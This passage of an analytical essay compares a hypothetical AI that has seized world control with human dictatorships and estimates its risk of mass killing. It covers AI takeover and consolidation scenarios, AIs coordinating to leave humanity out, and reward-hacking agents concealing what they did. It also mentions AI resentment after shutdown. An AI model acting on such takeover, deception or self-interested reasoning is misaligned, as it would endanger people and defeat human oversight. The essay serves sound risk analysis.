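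AIs might also settle their rivalries better than people do. Human rivals can't prove they will keep a promise. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs solve this problem by designing a successor bound to carry out their agreement and gradually replacing themselves with it. If something like this is possible, it might remove one of the main causes of killing under human regimes. A commenter on Soares's post objects that game theory makes coordination hard for anyone, including AIs.

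A deal between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. It would remove a reason to kill them, but it may also make it easier to take what they have. Another commenter suggests that AIs could divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. A third compares AIs to colonial powers, which constantly fought each other while they conquered everyone else.

A single AI could have internal rivals too. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has to work out how to make its successor share its goals, after its own developers failed to make it share theirs. An AI that got this wrong might be in danger from its successor. It seems safer from internal rivals than a dictator only if it understands its successors better than Stalin understood his colleagues.

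Eager police chiefs made the Soviet terror much larger. An AI could staff its police with copies of itself, which would have no careers to protect or superiors to impress, so they should be less prone to excessive violence of this kind.

However, the way developers train AIs could bring the problem back. Christiano notes that developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He warns that the agents could end up pursuing goals that merely correlate with reward, and could hide what they had done. If a dominant AI delegated security to systems like these, they might report imaginary threats because they had learned to do whatever raised their scores. If the dominant AI couldn't check their reports, it would have much the same problem as Stalin, whose police produced confessions to plots that didn't exist.

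Human subordinates also refuse to kill, as some officials did in Catalonia and Rwanda. Drones would be unlikely to refuse. So an AI might do less unplanned killing than a human regime, but if it did decide on a massacre, nobody would be in a position to stop it.

### Revenge, grand plans and the need for people

Revenge is probably the historical cause of violence that a dominant AI would be least likely to share. Unlike the victors in a civil war, an AI wouldn't have lost relatives. But it could still have learned something like resentment from human writing, or from being shut down and retrained. Christiano says AIs "may just not like humans very much".

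In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt considers that an AI might come out of training with strong preferences about people, since people feature so heavily in it. He thinks most AIs would settle on less specific preferences after reflection, so he gives this cause only a 4% chance of leading to extinction. If an AI did have a lasting wish to harm people, consolidating control would not weaken it, and the wish might not fade over time the way human anger tends to as people grow old.

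The wish to remake society is a much closer match to the case of an AI. Revolutionary governments could begin projects such as Mao's Great Leap Forward only after they had conquered the country. An AI that wanted to cover the land with factories would also have to take control first, and most of the deaths could be a by-product of the project, as they were in the famine that the Great Leap Forward caused.

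People could sometimes survive a revolution by doing as the new rulers wanted. Obedience might not save them from an AI's industrial project, which could deprive them of air and food. But while communist leaders couldn't transform a country without transforming the lives of its people, an AI could build almost everything it wanted away from people if it accepted a small delay. The question is then whether it would care about people enough to do so.

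The comparison with coups is weakest on whether the new rulers need a population. Greenblatt observes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless and thinks this partly carries over to AI. Readers of the Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders show restraint because they want people to rule over and because foreign governments may punish massacres with sanctions. An AI that had taken over the world would have neither reason for restraint. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens, yet indiscriminate killing doesn't especially help coups there.

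The evidence on governments that live on oil revenue supports both sides to some extent, because these governments tend to be more abusive but most have never carried out a mass killing. An AI might depend on people even less than an oil state does, since it might need no human workers, soldiers or buyers.

Soares uses horses to make a similar point. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he thinks the remaining ones are alive because some people like having them around. A population can also fall because fewer are born, so the example is less grim than it sounds. But it suggests that people who were no longer useful would depend entirely on the AI's preferences.

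Being useless would remove some dangers, since a ruler that needed nothing from people would have no reason to rob or overwork them.

Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who expects to stay has reason to spare his subjects, and a similar argument applies to a patient AI. It would not need people's taxes, but a month's delay to spare them would make very little difference to it over billions of years. An AI that cared mainly about the near future would behave more like Olson's roving bandit, and Greenblatt lists such impatience among the reasons why a slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough. He adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would gain less from it and be more willing to accept a deal.

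### How a falling risk adds up

Even if a dominant AI became less dangerous each year, the total risk could still be high. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a mass killing starts at 5% a year and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. Over all time, the yearly risks add up to 0.05 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance that a mass killing ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%.

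A constant risk of 1% a year looks much smaller at the start, but over a century *R* reaches 1 and the chance is about 63%.

The last column of the table shows a third case, in which the yearly risk is 5% divided by (1 + *t*/10), where *t* is the number of years since the takeover. This risk also starts at 5% and halves in the first ten years, but after that it falls more and more slowly.

| Years since takeover | Risk halves every ten years | Risk stays at 1% a year | Risk falls more and more slowly |
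|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 29% |
| 50 | 50% | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 51% | 63% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 51% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

After about 23 years, the halving risk drops below 1% a year, so anyone who compared only the current rates would think that AI safer. But until about year 72, it is still more likely than the other AI to have already carried out a mass killing, because most of its risk comes early, as it did in Spain after 1939.

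In the last column, the risk keeps falling and is below half a percent a year after a century. But it falls too slowly to stop the total from climbing towards 100%. This would matter a great deal for an AI that might hold power for thousands of years, though it hardly matters for human regimes, which seldom last more than a few decades.

The calculation also assumes that the risk can fall gradually while people observe it. If the first mass killing killed everyone, nobody would be alive to see a lower rate later. In the ending of AI 2027, there is almost no killing from 2027 to 2029, and then nearly the whole species dies in 2030.

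### Where the comparison breaks down

Hutchinson notes that a dictator's natural death has often ended the dictatorship. An AI might never die, so people couldn't count on outliving a cruel one. A kind one might also last, without the succession struggles that have led to many purges.

Human rulers also depend on followers for as long as they rule. Even Stalin needed millions of people to work, fight and carry out orders. An AI would at first need people to run its power stations and protect its data centres, but it could then replace them with machines. Consolidation would therefore give an AI an independence that no dictator has had, so there is no historical example of how a ruler would use it.

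The rulers in these cases were human and had human needs. Hutchinson observes that people tend to have goals that are easier to achieve with other people alive, whereas an AI's goals might be completely different. She also reports that today's AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing and understand human aims better than many people expected ten years ago, which is some reason to hope their goals will be less alien. But human writing is full of cruelty as well as kindness, and an AI could understand what people want without wanting them to have it.

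Historical rulers and their subjects were all human, so the nearest comparison for an AI that has taken control may be the way people have treated other species. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses this comparison among several others to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. He collects figures on how many species have died out, or may die out, because of a newly capable one, including large animals that disappeared soon after people first arrived and projected losses among mammals. His figures range from 0 to 67%, with an average of either 6.7% or 0.5%, depending on how he calculates it.

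People have mostly driven species to extinction by hunting them or taking over their habitats. People rarely did this to protect their own power, so becoming secure gave them no reason to stop. This pattern is closer to what Soares fears than anything in the history of civil wars. But Freitas-Groff warns that the causes of extinction in nature may differ from the causes of an extinction involving AI.

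His other comparisons include earlier inventions, product defects, and known extinction risks such as asteroids. He uses governments only to estimate how much of the world's resources an AI might control, not how many people it might kill. Together, his comparisons suggest that the chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range allows for the possibility that no AI ever takes over, so it isn't an alternative to Greenblatt's 25%.

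Freitas-Groff offers these figures as a starting point and expects people to adjust them. He acknowledges that people can pick comparisons that suit their side, but thinks the exercise still shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. He becomes more worried about AI as he gives more weight to what humans have done to animals.
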